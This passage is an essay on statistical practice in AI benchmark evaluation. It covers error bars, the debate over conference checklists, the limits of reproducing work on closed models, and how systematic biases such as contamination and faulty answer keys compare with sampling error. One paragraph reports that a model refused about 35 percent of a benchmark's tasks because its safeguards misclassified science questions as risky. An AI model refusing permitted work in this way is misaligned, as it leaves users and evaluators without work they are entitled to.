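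One participant in the discussion under Hullman's post argued that the problem is what papers conclude. Authors imply that their method should replace everything before it, when there would be little to object to if they wrote only that they had found a couple of situations where it did better. The commenter whom Recht endorses replied that overgeneralising is itself a systematic error, which error bars do not account for.

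That answer is only partly right. Error bars over test questions cannot show whether a method will work in another programming language. But a researcher who trains a network once and declares the training method superior has generalised from one seed, and repeated runs with different seeds measure how much the result varies.

Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, criticises both sides. The statistician Weijie Su had asked in a paper's title whether language models "need" statistical foundations. Gelman thinks the models would benefit from new statistical ideas but plainly don't need them, since they already work. He calls the NeurIPS checklist "absolutely nuts" and thinks its attention to significance and error bars is a bad idea. But he argues that a foolish committee's advice does not make statistics a bunch of arbitrary rules. Su replied that he chose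 the word "need" deliberately, because language models answer partly at random and so no deterministic check can establish that they are trustworthy.

Recht and Gelman disagree less than their language suggests. Both dislike mandates, and Recht approvingly quotes Gelman's remark that he values preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) but wouldn't want to require it. Part of the disagreement may come from how computer scientists are taught statistics. *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022) observes that many take only an introductory statistics course and come to equate classical statistics with significance tests. When they reject the verdict "significant", they also reject paired differences and intervals for the size of those differences.

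Miller's case for error bars does not depend on thresholds. An evaluation is an experiment, so evaluators should plan its size and report its precision as other experimenters do. The same reasoning also answers Recht's argument about shared code, because running someone's code is another experiment. Anthropic measured Claude Fable 5 at 42.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the public leaderboard had it at 44.5. Anthropic called the 2.5-point difference noise. The formula it apparently used gives that difference a standard error of 3.2 points, which supports that reading. Without a standard error, a person who reruns the code and gets a different score cannot tell whether the original claim has failed.

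Whether NeurIPS should require such figures is a separate question. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* warns that nobody can predict what would happen if machine learning suddenly required statistical significance, because the field has relied so much on small improvements and shared code. If reviewers began to reward p-values below 0.05, authors would have a new reason to search for them.

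### Open code and closed models

Open checking catches errors that a significance test would miss, though not always quickly. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a colleague who spent three months trying to improve min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next token. The min-p paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission in 2025 to ICLR, another leading conference. The colleague found that he could make almost any sampling method look best if he didn't control for hyperparameter tuning.

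This case supports both sides. The error was systematic, as Recht would expect, and outsiders found it by trying the method. But reviewers had already given the paper one of the conference's top scores, and the check took months of work. *Position* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) proposes that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, so that researchers get credit for such work.

Outsiders often cannot repeat experiments on the strongest closed models. NeurIPS asks for some path to reproducing or verifying results, but accepts that access to a closed model may be limited. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outsiders' attempts to test Claude Fable 5. Evaluators reported that the model refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Its safeguards treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model, Claude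 Opus 4.8, partway through. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

Long running times are an obstacle even when researchers have access. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering tasks, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each. Five attempts per task could take about 3,400 hours of running time for one model.

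Recht regards much research on closed models as the study of proprietary software, from which outsiders can learn little. Even if that is so, companies and governments still have to choose among these models. When nobody outside can rerun a test, the developer's account of how precise the result is becomes more valuable. A developer could also publish the score for each question and attempt without releasing the model, which would let anyone calculate a paired and clustered standard error.

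### How large are systematic errors?

Let b be the bias in a measured lead. Its typical total error is then:

total error = √(standard error² + b²)

In the 500-question example, Model A's lead has a standard error of 1.78 points. With a bias of 3 points, the total error is 3.5. Using ten times as many questions would cut the standard error to 0.56 but the total error only to 3.1.

A small bias does little harm to a significance test. If two models are equally good, a bias of a quarter of a standard error raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 5.7 percent. A bias of one standard error raises it to 17 percent, and a bias of two standard errors to 52 percent.

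Several published scores show how much the test set-up can matter:

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Change in score | Standard error for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser safeguards on the same model | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 5.1 points | 2.5 (of the difference) |
| Several cooperating agents instead of one | BrowseComp, Mythos 5 | 5.3 points | 0.9 (of one score) |
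| Tools allowed | Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | 4.1 points | 1.0 (of one score) |
| Three unintended solutions marked wrong | BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 0.24 points | 1.0 (of one score) |

The first row compares two versions of one model with identical weights. Their results differ by just over two of the standard errors Anthropic reports, so a significance test would find a difference. That difference is real for customers, who get one version or the other, but it is not evidence that one network is more capable.

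The test set-up can decide how models rank. On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information on the web, R&D World's table lists Opus 4.8 at 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent with several agents, while GPT-5.5 scores 84.4 percent. Opus 4.8 is either level with GPT-5.5 or about 4 points ahead, depending on which score is used. Computing resources can matter as much. The 6-point gap between tight and loose limits, mentioned earlier, is more than three times the standard error in the 500-question example. According to Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely fixes that problem with longer time limits and more memory for some tasks.

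Leaks can affect a score by much less than sampling error does. When Anthropic improved its search for unintended solutions on BrowseComp, it found three more in Opus 4.6's single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. But on a small benchmark, a few leaked questions could decide the result. On 49 research-mathematics problems taken from papers posted in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7, a difference of little more than two problems. Anthropic could not rule out that some of those papers' abstracts were in the training data.

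Faulty questions and marking are common too. Experts working for Anthropic corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a theoretical-physics benchmark, because they were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild software from its compiled form, Anthropic excluded 34 of 200 tasks because the original program itself failed too many of the tests. Anthropic also found that DeepSWE's hidden tests rejected some valid solutions by Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, and the tests may also have rejected valid solutions by other developers' models.

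A fault that makes both models lose marks on the same questions mostly cancels out when they are compared. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong and both models lose those marks, a true lead of 4 points shrinks to about 3.6. A fault that affects one model more than the other is a greater danger. For example, a safeguard may interrupt only one of them, or only one may happen to interpret an ambiguous question as intended.

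Evaluators can turn some systematic errors into measurable noise. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers, and Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations in a benchmark. Suppose Model A's true lead varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a claim about prompts in general, a test with one wording has a standard error of √(1.78² + 2²), or 2.7 points, and A's 4-point lead has a z-score of 1.5. Averaging over ten wordings lowers the standard error to at most 1.9 points and raises the z-score to at least 2.1. Averaging will not correct a wrong answer key, which somebody has to find by reading the questions.
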